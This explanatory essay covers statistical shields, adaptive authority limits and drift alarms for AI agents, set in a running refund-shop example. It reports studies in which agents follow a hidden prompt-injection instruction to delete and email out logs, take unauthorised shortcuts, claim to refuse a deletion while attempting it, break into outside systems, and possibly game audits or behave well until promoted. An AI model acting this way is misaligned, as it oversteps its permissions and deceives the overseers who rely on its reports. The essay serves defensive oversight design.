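Suppose the shop lets its agent send a refund to a new bank account when the customer asks. Thieves sometimes ask in a customer's name, and the shop can't recover the money afterwards. The engineer chooses some predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the customer has confirmed the new account". Their combined values are the state, so a transcript of any length is reduced to one of finitely many states, at most 1,024 for ten predicates. The engineer also lists the types of tool call, including HALT, which hands the case to a person, and the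 possible outcomes of each call in each state. The engineer doesn't need to know the probabilities of these outcomes.

A shield is a list of the actions that the agent may take in each state. HALT is always on the list. To see how a shield limits risk, suppose for now that the shop does know the probabilities:

| State | Action | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Not confirmed | Ask for confirmation | Customer confirms 60%, doesn't reply 30%, withdraws the claim 10% |
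| Not confirmed | Pay | Right account 85%, thief's account 10%, bank refuses 5% |
| Confirmed | Pay | Right account 98.5%, thief's account 0.5%, bank refuses 1% |

A payment, a refusal by the bank or a withdrawn claim ends the case. Let $V_k(s)$ be the chance of harm within $k$ more calls from state $s$ if the agent always makes the worst permitted choice. It is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the case has ended safely. With no calls left it is also 0 in every other state. Otherwise,

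$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ is the shield's list for state $s$ and $P$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes. Engineers call this calculation value iteration.

Without a shield, the worst agent pays at once, so the risk from the start is 10%. If the shield forbids unconfirmed payments, the agent has to ask first. The risk over two calls is 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.3%, and it never exceeds 0.5%, however many calls the agent makes. Because the formula takes the maximum at every step, no agent can exceed these risks, even if it remembers the whole transcript and chooses at random.

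### Allowing for errors in the estimates

In practice, the shop has to estimate these probabilities by counting outcomes in its logs. The estimate has one row for each pair of state and action. The number of samples in a row depends on the logged agent's choices, and those may have depended on earlier outcomes. For example, if the agent stopped making a certain payment after the first one went wrong, the sample size would depend on the results, and formulas for a fixed sample size would not apply.

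Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing a budget of $n_0$ samples per row before they look at the logs. They use the first $n_0$ and discard the rest. If a row has too few samples, they assume that the row's worst listed outcome could happen every time.

Each estimate then gets a confidence set with radius

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes in the row, $R$ the number of rows, and $1-\delta$ the confidence that every set contains the truth. The radius limits the sum of the absolute errors across a row's outcomes. With three outcomes, 50 rows and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 8.7. A budget of 1,000 samples per row gives a radius of about 0.13, and 100,000 gives 0.013.

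The worst distribution in the set moves up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. If 0.5% of logged payments made after confirmation went to thieves, the method uses a rate of 7.1% with 1,000 samples and 1.2% with 100,000. It then runs value iteration with these worst-case figures. With 95% confidence, the computed risk is at least as high as the true risk for every agent that obeys the shield.

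An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day and makes five calls per case produces 5,000 samples a day. If the calls are spread evenly across 50 rows, each row reaches 1,000 samples in ten days, but takes almost three years to reach 100,000.

The radius is wide partly because its formula covers every outcome, common or rare. If none of 1,000 payments had gone to a thief, the radius would still allow a theft rate of up to 6.6%. The reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to 50 rows at once, would allow only about 0.7%. According to Baheri and Wei, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exact binomial intervals of this kind, but takes its samples from a simulator. Its shields were conservative with small samples, while shields that ignored estimation error failed to guarantee safety.

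### Removing permissions until the risk is low enough

The engineer sets a risk budget, the highest acceptable chance of irreversible harm per task. A greedy procedure then looks for a shield that meets it:

1. Permit every action and calculate the worst-case risk from the start.
2. If the risk is over budget, find the actions that the worst agent would use, and calculate the risk without each of them.
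3. If removing one of them would meet the budget, prefer the removal that leaves the most risk, since it restricts the agent least. Otherwise, prefer the removal that lowers the risk most for its cost.
4. Choose a removal that leaves the task possible, if there is one, and repeat.

The penalty for removing an action is how often an agent doing the task properly would use it, plus a small constant. If the procedure minimized only the number of removals, it could often meet the budget by trapping the agent at the start.

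With a risk budget of 2% and 1,000 samples per row, the procedure would first forbid unconfirmed payments. This would reduce the risk from about 17% to about 7%, which is still over budget, so the procedure would also forbid confirmed payments, leaving the agent unable to pay new accounts. With 100,000 samples per row, the risk after the first step would be about 1%, so the agent could keep making confirmed payments.

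The procedure doesn't always find the least restrictive shield, but it always ends, because an agent that can only halt has no risk. The bound applies to a single task, so with 1,000 such tasks a day, a 1% bound would permit an average of ten irreversible losses a day.

### Experiments in two small environments

Baheri and Wei first used a setting where they could calculate the true risk, a grid of 49 squares with a forbidden block in the middle. Moves went wrong 16% of the time. They used 12,000 logged episodes to build a shield with a risk budget of 10%. Its certified bound was 7.2%, and its true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They then repeated the process with 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed within the bound and the budget every time.

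The second environment was a simulated file system, where the agent had to get confirmation and then change a production file. It caused harm if it gave itself access before confirmation and then wrote or deleted, or if it deleted files elsewhere and then sent something out. Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from the logs of a careful scripted agent that never caused harm in either way.

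| Shield | Certified risk | Harm caused by an adversarial agent | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certified for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of tasks behind each of these shields, so its success rate would not have revealed the two that failed. The fourth row also shows the problem with predicting violations from one agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a model of an agent's behaviour and intervenes before a predicted violation, but the model may no longer fit after the shop replaces the agent.

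The certified risk of 0% comes more from the lists of possible outcomes than from the estimated probabilities. With 4,000 samples per row, the possibility of directly causing harm would raise a permitted call's estimated risk by about three percentage points, so the shield apparently removed every route to harm that the lists allowed. The grid is therefore the better test of the statistics.

Finally, they put seven controllers behind the same shield without refitting it: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models that were each run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, about a quarter of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows results for the scripted agent and for each language model at its less random setting.

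| Controller | Unsafe without the shield | Success without the shield | Success with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely, so the average rate of unsafe episodes in this test is at most 0.29%, with 95% confidence. The largest model had followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes, and the shield stopped it by blocking 39 delete calls. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often because, after a refusal, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

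Logs recorded without a gate are not enough to predict how an agent will behave, or how often it will complete its tasks, once a gate blocks some of its calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that two systems can produce identical logs without a gate, yet when blocked, one may stop safely while the other tries a new violation. In Ray's tests, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of 949 episodes, but it also blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In paired runs of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei's bound already allows for agents that react to refusals, but a designer has to run the agent behind the shield to learn how useful the agent will be.

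### What the predicates have to capture

The certificate assumes that, given the state and the action available to the gate, the earlier transcript has no further effect on the outcome. Suppose customers can confirm a payment by phone or by email, and thieves often control the email account. The logged agent always phoned, so payments after confirmation looked safe. A new agent that emails would reach the same "confirmed" state and lose far more money. The shop would need to add a predicate to the state that records the confirmation channel.

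Baheri and Wei calculate what a small violation costs. If two histories that lead to the same state can change the outcome distribution by at most $\eta$, measured in the same way as the radius, the bound over $T$ steps grows by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}T\eta$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and 20 steps, this adds 0.10, five times the shop's whole risk budget of 2%.

They also test the assumption by checking whether outcomes in the logs depend on the previous state. They found no dependence in 160 rows of the grid or 15 rows of the file system. When they deliberately removed the confirmation predicate, the test flagged four of seven rows. But the test can't confirm that $\eta$ is small enough. The largest difference in the intact file system was 0.08, which would add 0.40 to the bound over ten steps. Chance could easily have produced that difference, since the largest difference in shuffled data exceeded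 0.20 in 5% of cases. A dependence large enough to ruin the certificate could therefore go unnoticed.

The list of possible outcomes also has to be complete. If a software update makes the payment tool occasionally pay twice and "paid twice" isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds. The only harm in listing outcomes that never happen is a wider confidence set.

The environment must also respond the same way to every agent. A file system deletes a file regardless of which model sends the command. The assumption is much weaker for the refund shop, because customers react to an agent's wording and thieves may look for weaknesses in a new model. If the shop replaces its language model, the old certificate still applies to the file tools, but the shop should check again how customers respond.

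### Updating the certificate while the agent runs

An autonomy controller can use these certificates without collecting new data. The 95% confidence applies to the estimates, so it covers every shield the shop builds from them. The shop could calculate shields for risk budgets of 1%, 2% and 5%, and let the controller choose one before each case. The controller shouldn't loosen the shield during a case, because each bound assumes the same shield applies throughout.

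If the shop recalculated the certificate every evening with all the samples so far, each evening would be another chance for an estimate to fall outside its confidence set. Over many evenings, the chance of at least one error could rise well above 5%.

One solution is to schedule the updates. The shop could plan twelve monthly certificates, each with fresh logs, a preset number of samples and a twelfth of the 5% error allowance. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples per row, the radius would grow from 0.13 to 0.15.

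Another solution is a time-uniform bound, which holds at every sample size simultaneously. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses such bounds for an agent that keeps learning, and the bounds remain valid even if the data determine when to stop. For the same example, a bound of this type gives a radius of about 0.16. It would also let the shop use the samples that a fixed budget discards. In the grid experiment, Baheri and Wei's shield forbade 50.5% of state–action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used every sample. Baheri and Wei leave online updating to future work.

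*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a choice that any such system has to make between a robust shield, which assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data, and an optimistic one, which assumes the best. An optimistic shield lets the agent try more actions but doesn't protect against errors in the estimates.

A robust shield can stay stuck at its current restrictions because, like a tight refund limit, it prevents the logs from showing the outcomes of forbidden actions. If the outcome of a payment doesn't depend on whether the agent or a clerk makes it, the clerks' payments can supply the missing data. However, clerks may notice signs of theft that no predicate captures, which would make their payments safer than the agent's.

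None of these statistical methods handles a change in the environment itself. When a fraud ring arrives, the old samples no longer describe the risk, so someone at the shop has to notice the change and discard them. The affected rows then have too few samples, and the shield blocks the dangerous payments until new data arrive.

### When the certificate depends on the agent

A shield reads the state and looks up a fixed list, so the agent gains nothing by asking repeatedly. Many gates instead test each proposal separately, for instance with a judge model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* shows why a certificate for such a gate depends on the agent. Suppose the test wrongly passes each harmful proposal with a probability of 5%. If its errors are independent and the agent tries $k$ different harmful proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

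$$1 - 0.95^k$$

or 40% for ten attempts and 92% for 50. The agent needn't intend any harm, since ordinary planners also retry after a rejection. The risk doesn't grow if the test makes the same error on every proposal. But if the shop doesn't know how the errors are related, replacing its model with a more persistent one may make the gate unsafe.

To avoid this, the gate has to determine the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the agent's proposals, and the designer has to limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe action. The paper proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit, whatever the agent, on how often the gate lets an unsafe proposal through. The bound for a whole task is the sum of the risks at each step plus the risk that the fallback fails, so twenty steps at 0.1% and a fallback risk of 0.5% give a bound of 2.5%.

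The agent must also be unable to bypass the gate. A gate that skips its check when the agent reports high confidence fails this requirement, because an agent could always report high confidence. The agent's suggestions may narrow the permitted set but not widen it.

Baheri and Wei's shield meets these conditions as long as the gate reads its predicates correctly. This is easy for "the file is in a protected folder" but hard for "this person is the customer". If the gate reads 13 facts, each correctly 95% of the time and with independent errors, it gets them all right only 51% of the time. Judge models are also difficult to calibrate with few examples. When Ray tried to limit 23 judges to missing at most 5% of harmful instructions, every calibrated gate blocked everything, because 35 harmful examples split into two halves were too few for any other threshold to meet the target. With a 10%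 target, the gate that used the judge Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

A better test can't help if the available information doesn't distinguish the cases. Let $\delta$ now be the total variation distance between what the gate sees in a safe case and in an unsafe one, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any observation or set of observations. If the gate wrongly blocks the action in the safe case with probability $\beta$ and makes an error in the unsafe case with probability $\alpha$, then

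$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Suppose a thief who controls a customer's mailbox looks almost the same to the gate as the customer does, with $\delta = 0.1$. If the gate lets through 80% of genuine customers' transfers, it will also let through at least 70% of the thief's.

The shop could give the gate more information, for example by phoning the number on the original order before changing an account. It could also restrict the agent to actions that are safe either way, such as a refund to the original card. If neither is possible, the gate should send the case to the clerk, who will need better information than the gate received.

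## Designing for an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict

A certificate built from last month's logs is valid only if the agent's surroundings still respond as they did then. Most of the other methods also assume something stays the same, and an AI agent can break these assumptions in at least six ways.

| Difficulty | Example in the refund shop | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | The supplier updates the language model overnight | Past measurements describe the present agent |
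| Long context | The agent treats the 200th case differently because the first 199 are still in its context | A few recorded facts determine what happens next |
| Abrupt response | One more euro on the limit changes how the agent treats a whole class of claims | A small change in the limit has a small effect |
| Heavy-tailed harm | Most errors cost €30, but a very rare one costs €500,000 | The recent average predicts future losses |
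| Many agents acting together | Fifty copies make the same mistake on the same day | Errors are independent |
| Response to the limit | The agent behaves well until the shop raises its limit | Behaviour doesn't depend on the controller's rule |

The conformal bound on the average number of harms holds for all six as long as some setting stops the harm, but it doesn't limit the size of any one harm.

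### Measured changes in agents' behaviour

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* tested 13 language models on 648 tasks, each with a slower permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email could use the contact record it already had or search a manager's mailbox. Depending on the model, between 3% and 61% of runs contained a violation. A company that switched from the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model would see almost the same success rate, 91.9% before and 91.7% after. But violations would rise from 43% to 55% of runs, and a test of task success would miss the change.

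These rates don't predict ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks on which two trial models had sometimes taken a shortcut. One of those trial models later had the highest violation rate, possibly because of this selection. The violations were mostly avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the tasks without one.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated single prompts and counted the distinct answers. With the model's randomness setting at 0.7, every answer was different in some conditions. At zero, the share of distinct answers fell as low as 9%. The shop should measure this variation before it blames an update for a change in the agent's behaviour.

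*ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long coding sessions, models from ten organisations lost some of the helpful-assistant manner their developers had trained into them. Inserting one short exchange reliably restored it, but replacing earlier messages with a summary did not. The main results come from a single session, although the published collection contains 57 sessions from 29 people. The researchers measured manner, not harm, and the agents' tool calls improved on the same task because the context held useful information. The refund shop could start every case with an empty context, but the agent would then forget a fraud pattern it had noticed an hour earlier.

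Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, on four tasks of at most ten turns. In one run, the user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent refused, calling this unethical and illegal, then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. A monitor that relied only on the agent's stated refusal would have missed the attempt. The scoring was strict, counting any tool call on a harmful request as unsafe, even reading a file.

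The most alarming numbers come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that behaviour could degrade in nearly half of long-running agents in multi-agent systems, with 42% less task success and 3.2 times as much human intervention. None of these studies measured how the harm rate of an agent in service changes over months, which is the information the shop's controller needs.

### Jumps, rare large losses and shared faults

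Suppose the shop writes the limit into the agent's instructions, and the agent stops asking for photos of damaged goods once the limit reaches €40. The harm rate is 0.6% for limits below €40 and 1.6% for limits of €40 or more, so no limit gives exactly 1%. With a gain of €10, the controller moves the limit from €40 to €34, €38, €42, €36 and back to €40, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. The average harm rate is 1%, but the Lyapunov argument for convergence fails because it requires the effect of each euro to lie within known bounds. A smaller gain would reduce the swings in the limit, but the harm rate would still jump by one percentage point whenever the limit crossed €40.

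Harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large losses make up most of the total. Suppose ten of the day's 1,000 cases end in a wrong refund averaging €30, and in one case in 50,000 the agent emails the customer database to a stranger, which costs €500,000. Wrong refunds cost an average of €0.30 per case, and leaks cost €10. But a month of 30,000 cases has a 55% chance of containing no leak, and in such a month the average cost in the shop's records would be about 3% of the true average.

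Shared faults reduce what the shop can learn from its audits. If it runs $n$ copies of the agent and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, one audited case from each copy is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. For 50 copies and a correlation of 0.2, this is fewer than five. The copies can also do more damage together than any single gate can see. If each copy pays €50 to the same thief, the shop loses €2,500 without any of them exceeding its limit.

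### Adaptive control and the Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller can handle a changing plant by estimating how the plant responds while controlling it, and adjusting its own settings to match. The refund controller could estimate $b$, the number of percentage points the harm rate falls for each one-euro cut, and use a gain of $0.5/b$. When $b$ is 0.05, the gain is €10. If a fraud ring doubles $b$, the gain falls to €5 and the loop is as stable as before.

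Proofs that such controllers are stable also need assumptions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) assumes, in what it calls the ideal case, that the designer knows the delay, an upper limit on the complexity of the plant's equations, and whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. The refund agent could violate all three assumptions. The time auditors need may vary, earlier conversations may affect later ones in ways that no short equation captures, and an agent that pays in instalments reverses the effect of the limit.

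By the end of the 1970s, several groups had published stability proofs for adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how these controllers could fail when the plant had a fast component that the designer had left out. Their example was

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

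where $u$ is the input, $y$ the output, and $s$ the variable with which engineers write differential equations as algebra. The designer models only the first factor, a slow response that fades over about a second. The second factor settles about 15 times as fast, so leaving it out seems harmless.

If the controller feeds back the output with a fixed gain $k$, the behaviour of the full system depends on the polynomial

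$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k$$

and the system is stable for positive $k$ as long as $31 \times 259$ exceeds $229 + 458k$, or $k$ is below about 17. An adaptive controller, however, keeps changing $k$. It does so at a rate proportional to the product of the output error $e$ and a measured signal $w$. Suppose a disturbance adds a hum of the same frequency to both, so that $e = a\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$ and $w = w_0 + c\sin\omega t$. Then

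$$\int_0^t w\,e\,d\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\cos\varphi\;t + \text{bounded terms}$$

The error averages zero, but its product with the signal usually doesn't. The gain therefore drifts until the system becomes unstable.

In one simulation, the command was a constant 2 and the disturbance was $0.5\sin 8t$. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the gain kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3 also led to instability, after the output had looked steady for much longer. Reducing the disturbance only delays the failure, and halving it quadruples the delay. The same could happen to an autonomy controller whose harm rate looks steady, so the shop should plot the estimate of $b$ and the gain as well as the harm rate.

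In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that physical systems under these controllers would eventually become unstable. By 1985 they accepted that enough variation in the command might prevent the drift, though perhaps only for extremely small modelling errors. They wanted adaptive control used only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller, unless designers dealt with the problem. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues later proposed a supervisor of this kind in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. The adaptive rule proposes a controller, and the supervisor decides whether to use it based on that controller's recent record.

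According to a timeline by IEEE CSS (2021), the control engineers' professional society, engineers responded to the counterexample with various modifications that made adaptive control more robust. Industry then adopted it widely. But the guarantees became more limited. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), they are no longer global once designers allow for unmodelled dynamics and constraints. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability only if the unmodelled part stays below a threshold relative to the system's inputs and outputs. Using a larger neural network as the model may reduce the unmodelled part, but it may also lower the threshold. For language-model agents, designers still lack the error bound they would need to compare with this threshold.

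### Varying the limit to learn its effect

The controller can't estimate $b$ unless the limit changes. Suppose the loop has settled and the limit moves by only €0.20 overnight. This changes the true harm rate by 0.01 percentage points, while chance typically changes the measured rate by about 0.45 points from one day to the next. The estimate of $b$ could easily be wrong by 2 points per euro, which is 40 times the true value of $b$, and could have the wrong sign.

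Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal how the plant responds. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives a formal definition. A probing signal $d_t$ is persistently exciting of order $n$ if the average of

$$\begin{bmatrix} d_{t-1}\\ \vdots\\ d_{t-n}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} d_{t-1} & \cdots & d_{t-n}\end{bmatrix}$$

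is a positive definite matrix. This means that no fixed combination of the last $n$ values is always zero.

If the shop alternately raises and lowers its limit by €5, any two consecutive changes add up to zero, so the signal has only order one and the shop couldn't separate the effect of today's limit from a delayed effect of yesterday's. Choosing the direction by a coin flip each day solves this. After 40 days, the standard error of $b$ would be about $0.3/(5\sqrt{40}) \approx 0.01$, a fifth of its true value. The shop would expect 2.5 more wrong refunds on each day with a higher limit and 2.5 fewer on each day with a lower one. Rohrs and colleagues say that slow variation matters most, so the shop may have to hold each setting long enough for customers and clerks to respond.

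Controlling a system conflicts with learning about it, because control aims to steady the system, while estimation requires exciting it (*Persistently Exciting Tube MPC*, 2015). Engineers call this the dual control problem, and *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) traces it to Feldbaum's work of 1960–61. An autonomy controller that prevents harm therefore yields little data on where harm begins, which adds to the problem of censored outcomes.

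*High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) shows that, for linear systems, an experiment has to vary only the uncertain parts of the system. If the shop is unsure only about gift cards, it can reduce the cost of probing by leaving the limit on other refunds alone. For actions too dangerous to probe, a designer has to base the limits on how much harm an error would do, without knowing how close the agent is to making one.

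In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström advised designers to add perturbations or switch the adaptation off during periods with too little variation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". For the refund shop, switching it off would mean keeping the last trusted gain until the limit has moved enough to support a new estimate.

### When the agent responds to the limit

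A fraud ring that picks its targets at random is a disturbance, because it would arrive whatever rule the shop used to set its limit. A ring that learns the rule and paces its claims to avoid a demotion is responding strategically, and so is an agent that behaves well only until the shop promotes it. A bound on the worst possible behaviour can cover both disturbances and strategic behaviour, but an estimate from past data can't cover strategic behaviour because a good record may be part of the strategy.

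OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents exceeded the scope of a test and broke into other organisations' systems. Such incidents don't by themselves show that an agent responds to its score. The operator could test for that by telling some copies of the agent their score, withholding it from others under the same limits, and comparing their behaviour.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues for showing agents their terms, since an incentive the agent can't observe can't change what it does. Su's design puts a short record into the agent's context with its authority level, remaining budget, bonus terms and next review. Authority runs from level 0, reading files, to level 4, spending money or signing documents, which always needs approval. Level 3, which includes running code, requires a reputation of at least 0.8. At each review, the reputation $R$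 changes to

$$R' = (1-\eta)R + \eta\,\hat{s}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the latest score, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ the weight on it. With $\eta = 0.1$, an agent that starts at 0.5 and always scores 1 reaches 0.8 after nine reviews. This is equally true of a reliable agent and of one that will misbehave as soon as it can run code.

Su's counterargument is that an agent with a future has more to lose. Suppose careful work earns 3 units per period, while cutting corners earns 5 units once and nothing afterwards. If the agent weights each later period by a factor $\delta$, careful work pays when

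$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5$$

or $\delta \ge 0.4$. The calculation assumes that a lapse always ends the relationship. It also fails shortly before a planned replacement, when the agent has no future to protect. Su warns that rewarding continued operation could teach a capable agent to protect itself against being shut down.

Random audits make good behaviour harder to time. Su's system chooses at random which of the agent's claims of success to check, because an agent that can predict the checks can be honest only when one is due. If independent checks catch a false claim with probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the share of false claims that escape is

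$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-s_k)$$

Two independent checks that each catch half of the false claims would let a quarter of them through. If both checks use the same judge model and miss the same claims, half get through. The share of accepted claims that are false can be higher than the share of false claims that pass. If 60 of 100 claims are false and a quarter of those pass, 15 false claims are accepted along with the 40 true ones, so 27% of the accepted claims are false.

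In Su's simulation, the full system reduced the share of false claims from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su programmed the simulated agent to make fewer false claims under stricter checks. Without verification, the share was only 13.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on verification. The system also raised true success from 54% to 81%, which left fewer failures to misreport.

Su also ran two real language models on 60 short tasks, 240 runs in total. Telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect, and at most 1.7% of claims were false in any condition. This is weak evidence against strategic behaviour, because the tasks were short, an external program checked the answers, and the agents had no promotion to wait for. Su's theory also doesn't cover agents that adapt to the audit policy.

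For the refund shop, auditing a random 5% of cases would take a little over eight hours a day. The strongest argument against relying on audits is that an agent may need to misbehave only once. A 5% audit would miss a single harmful act 95% of the time, and would otherwise find it only after the damage was done. The shop could also tell the agent its limit, which the agent needs for planning, and withhold its score and the promotion threshold, though the agent might infer these from changes in the limit.

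### Wider bounds and automatic resets

The simplest way to guard against a model replacement is to design for a wider range of behaviour. If the shop thinks that an update could raise $b$ from 0.05 to as much as 0.5, it should use a gain of at most €2 to avoid overshoot. But while $b$ remains at 0.05, the controller then needs almost a week, instead of one day, to halve the distance to the right limit.

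Very wide bounds can make a guarantee useless. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes an adaptive controller from 1988 whose guaranteed bound grew so fast with the uncertainty that it ensured only negligible robustness. The main objection is that the shop can't justify any particular width. Its 0.5 is a guess, and if the agent's behaviour jumps at a limit of €40, no finite value of $b$ is large enough.

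Instead of preparing for every possible agent, the shop could watch for a change and then return the agent to low authority. A standard detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If $x_t$ is the number of wrong refunds on day $t$, the shop could calculate

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 14)$$

and raise an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 10. If the count goes from 10 to 18 a day at an unchanged limit, the sum reaches 4, 8 and then 12, so the alarm comes on the third day. With independent daily counts averaging 10, a false alarm would occur less than once in five years. After an alarm, or after any announced model update, the shop would cut the limit to €10 and discard its old estimates.

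This detector would usually miss a rise from 10 to 12 a day. Subtracting 11 instead of 14 would catch it in about ten days, but would cause a false alarm roughly every two months. Resets also reduce the agent's authority while it regains its old limit. If the supplier's monthly model update triggers a reset and recovery takes two weeks, the agent spends about half its time with reduced authority. The strongest case against automatic resets is that an attacker can trigger them. A burst of false claims just before Christmas could force the clerks to handle almost every refund during the busiest weeks of the year.

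### Caps that the controller cannot move

A fixed outer cap limits the damage when the controller's estimates are wrong. In a close precedent from adaptive control, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) set fixed bounds on an adaptive controller's gain. Their projection rule slows the gain's movement near the bound and prevents it from crossing, whatever the plant does. For a class of systems that includes Rohrs's example, they prove that this keeps the output bounded, but not that the output reaches its target.

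The bound must be high enough to control the most unstable plant the designer expects, and low enough not to excite the unmodelled part. In Rohrs's example, the fixed-gain calculation puts the bound below about 17. Similarly, the shop's caps of €50 per refund and €3,000 a day must leave the agent useful while limiting the loss to what the shop can afford. Since a payment cap doesn't cover data leaks, the shop should also withhold any tool that can export the customer database.

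A cap sometimes blocks useful work. After Christmas, legitimate refunds might reach the €3,000 cap by noon, and every later customer would have to wait for a clerk. The strongest case against relying on caps is that people can raise them even if the controller can't. They are most likely to do so when a cap is blocking the most payments, which could happen on a busy day or during an attack.

Even with a separate cap of €3,000 each, fifty agents can lose €150,000 in a day if they share a fault. A cap of €20,000 on the whole group limits the loss however closely the agents' errors are related, provided that every gate reserves the money from a shared counter before it pays. The counter adds some delay, and if it fails, every agent's payments stop.

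A shared cap also lets one faulty agent use up the money and stop the other 49. The shop could reserve €200 for each agent and share the remaining €10,000, but an agent might then run out of money while others left theirs unused.

Using models from several suppliers could make shared faults less likely, but it requires calibrating and testing each model separately. The benefit depends on how differently the models fail. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, the most common type of violation for each of the 13 models was accessing data that the task did not authorise.

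## Testing the controller and deciding what stays with people

The shop now has a controller, a drift alarm and a set of fixed outer caps. Before these affect 1,000 customers a day, it can test them in four stages:

1. Replay: the controller reads old audit results, and engineers check which limits it would have set.
2. Simulation: the controller runs against a computer model of the agent, customers and clerks, in which the harm rate responds to the limit.
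3. Shadow running: the controller reads live results and records its decisions, but a person still sets the limit.
4. Limited release: the controller sets the limit for a small share of customers.

### Why replay misleads

Replay is easy to run and finds programming errors, such as a reversed sign. But the recorded harm rates reflect the limits that applied at the time, so replay can't show how the controller's decisions would have changed them.

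Suppose the log covers two weeks of the fraud ring, with the limit fixed at €50 and a harm rate of 1.8% every day. In a replay, the controller cuts the limit by €8 each evening and reaches zero on the seventh. In live use, the same controller would have settled the limit at €34. Replay can also make a bad controller look sound. A gain of €45 per percentage point would make the real loop unstable, but the replay would show only a faster cut and no swings.

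Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, recommend withholding a score wherever there is too little data to support one. They tested a simulated decision policy with 24 components at three levels of demand, or 72 combinations in all. They refused to score 17 combinations because the policy used the components too rarely, and rejected one more because there was too little data for comparison. The shop should likewise record "not evaluated" for a limit of €60 if the agent has never paid more than €50 on its own.

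They also planted faults in the components. Across the 54 combinations it could score, their method never detected a fault that affected about 15% of a component's normal traffic, but always detected one that affected 95%. A planted fault is therefore a poor test if the agent rarely reaches it.

### What to simulate

A simulator avoids the main problem with replay because its harm rate changes with the limit. The shop should run at least six kinds of test:

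- Sudden decline: at a limit of €50, wrong refunds rise from 10 to 18 a day overnight.
- Gradual decline: the same rise takes 20 days. TRAP failed this kind of test.
- Oscillation: the agent's performance repeatedly worsens and recovers.
- Missing or delayed signals: the auditors skip three days or deliver their results a week late.
- False alarms: nothing changes for a simulated year, and the engineers count how often the controller restricts the agent.
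- Model replacement: the effect of each euro on the harm rate doubles, halves or reverses overnight.

Every candidate controller should face the same random draws, so that differences in the results can't come from luck. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* did this, and its tests of gradual decline reused the draws from its tests of sudden decline, changing only the timing of the decline.

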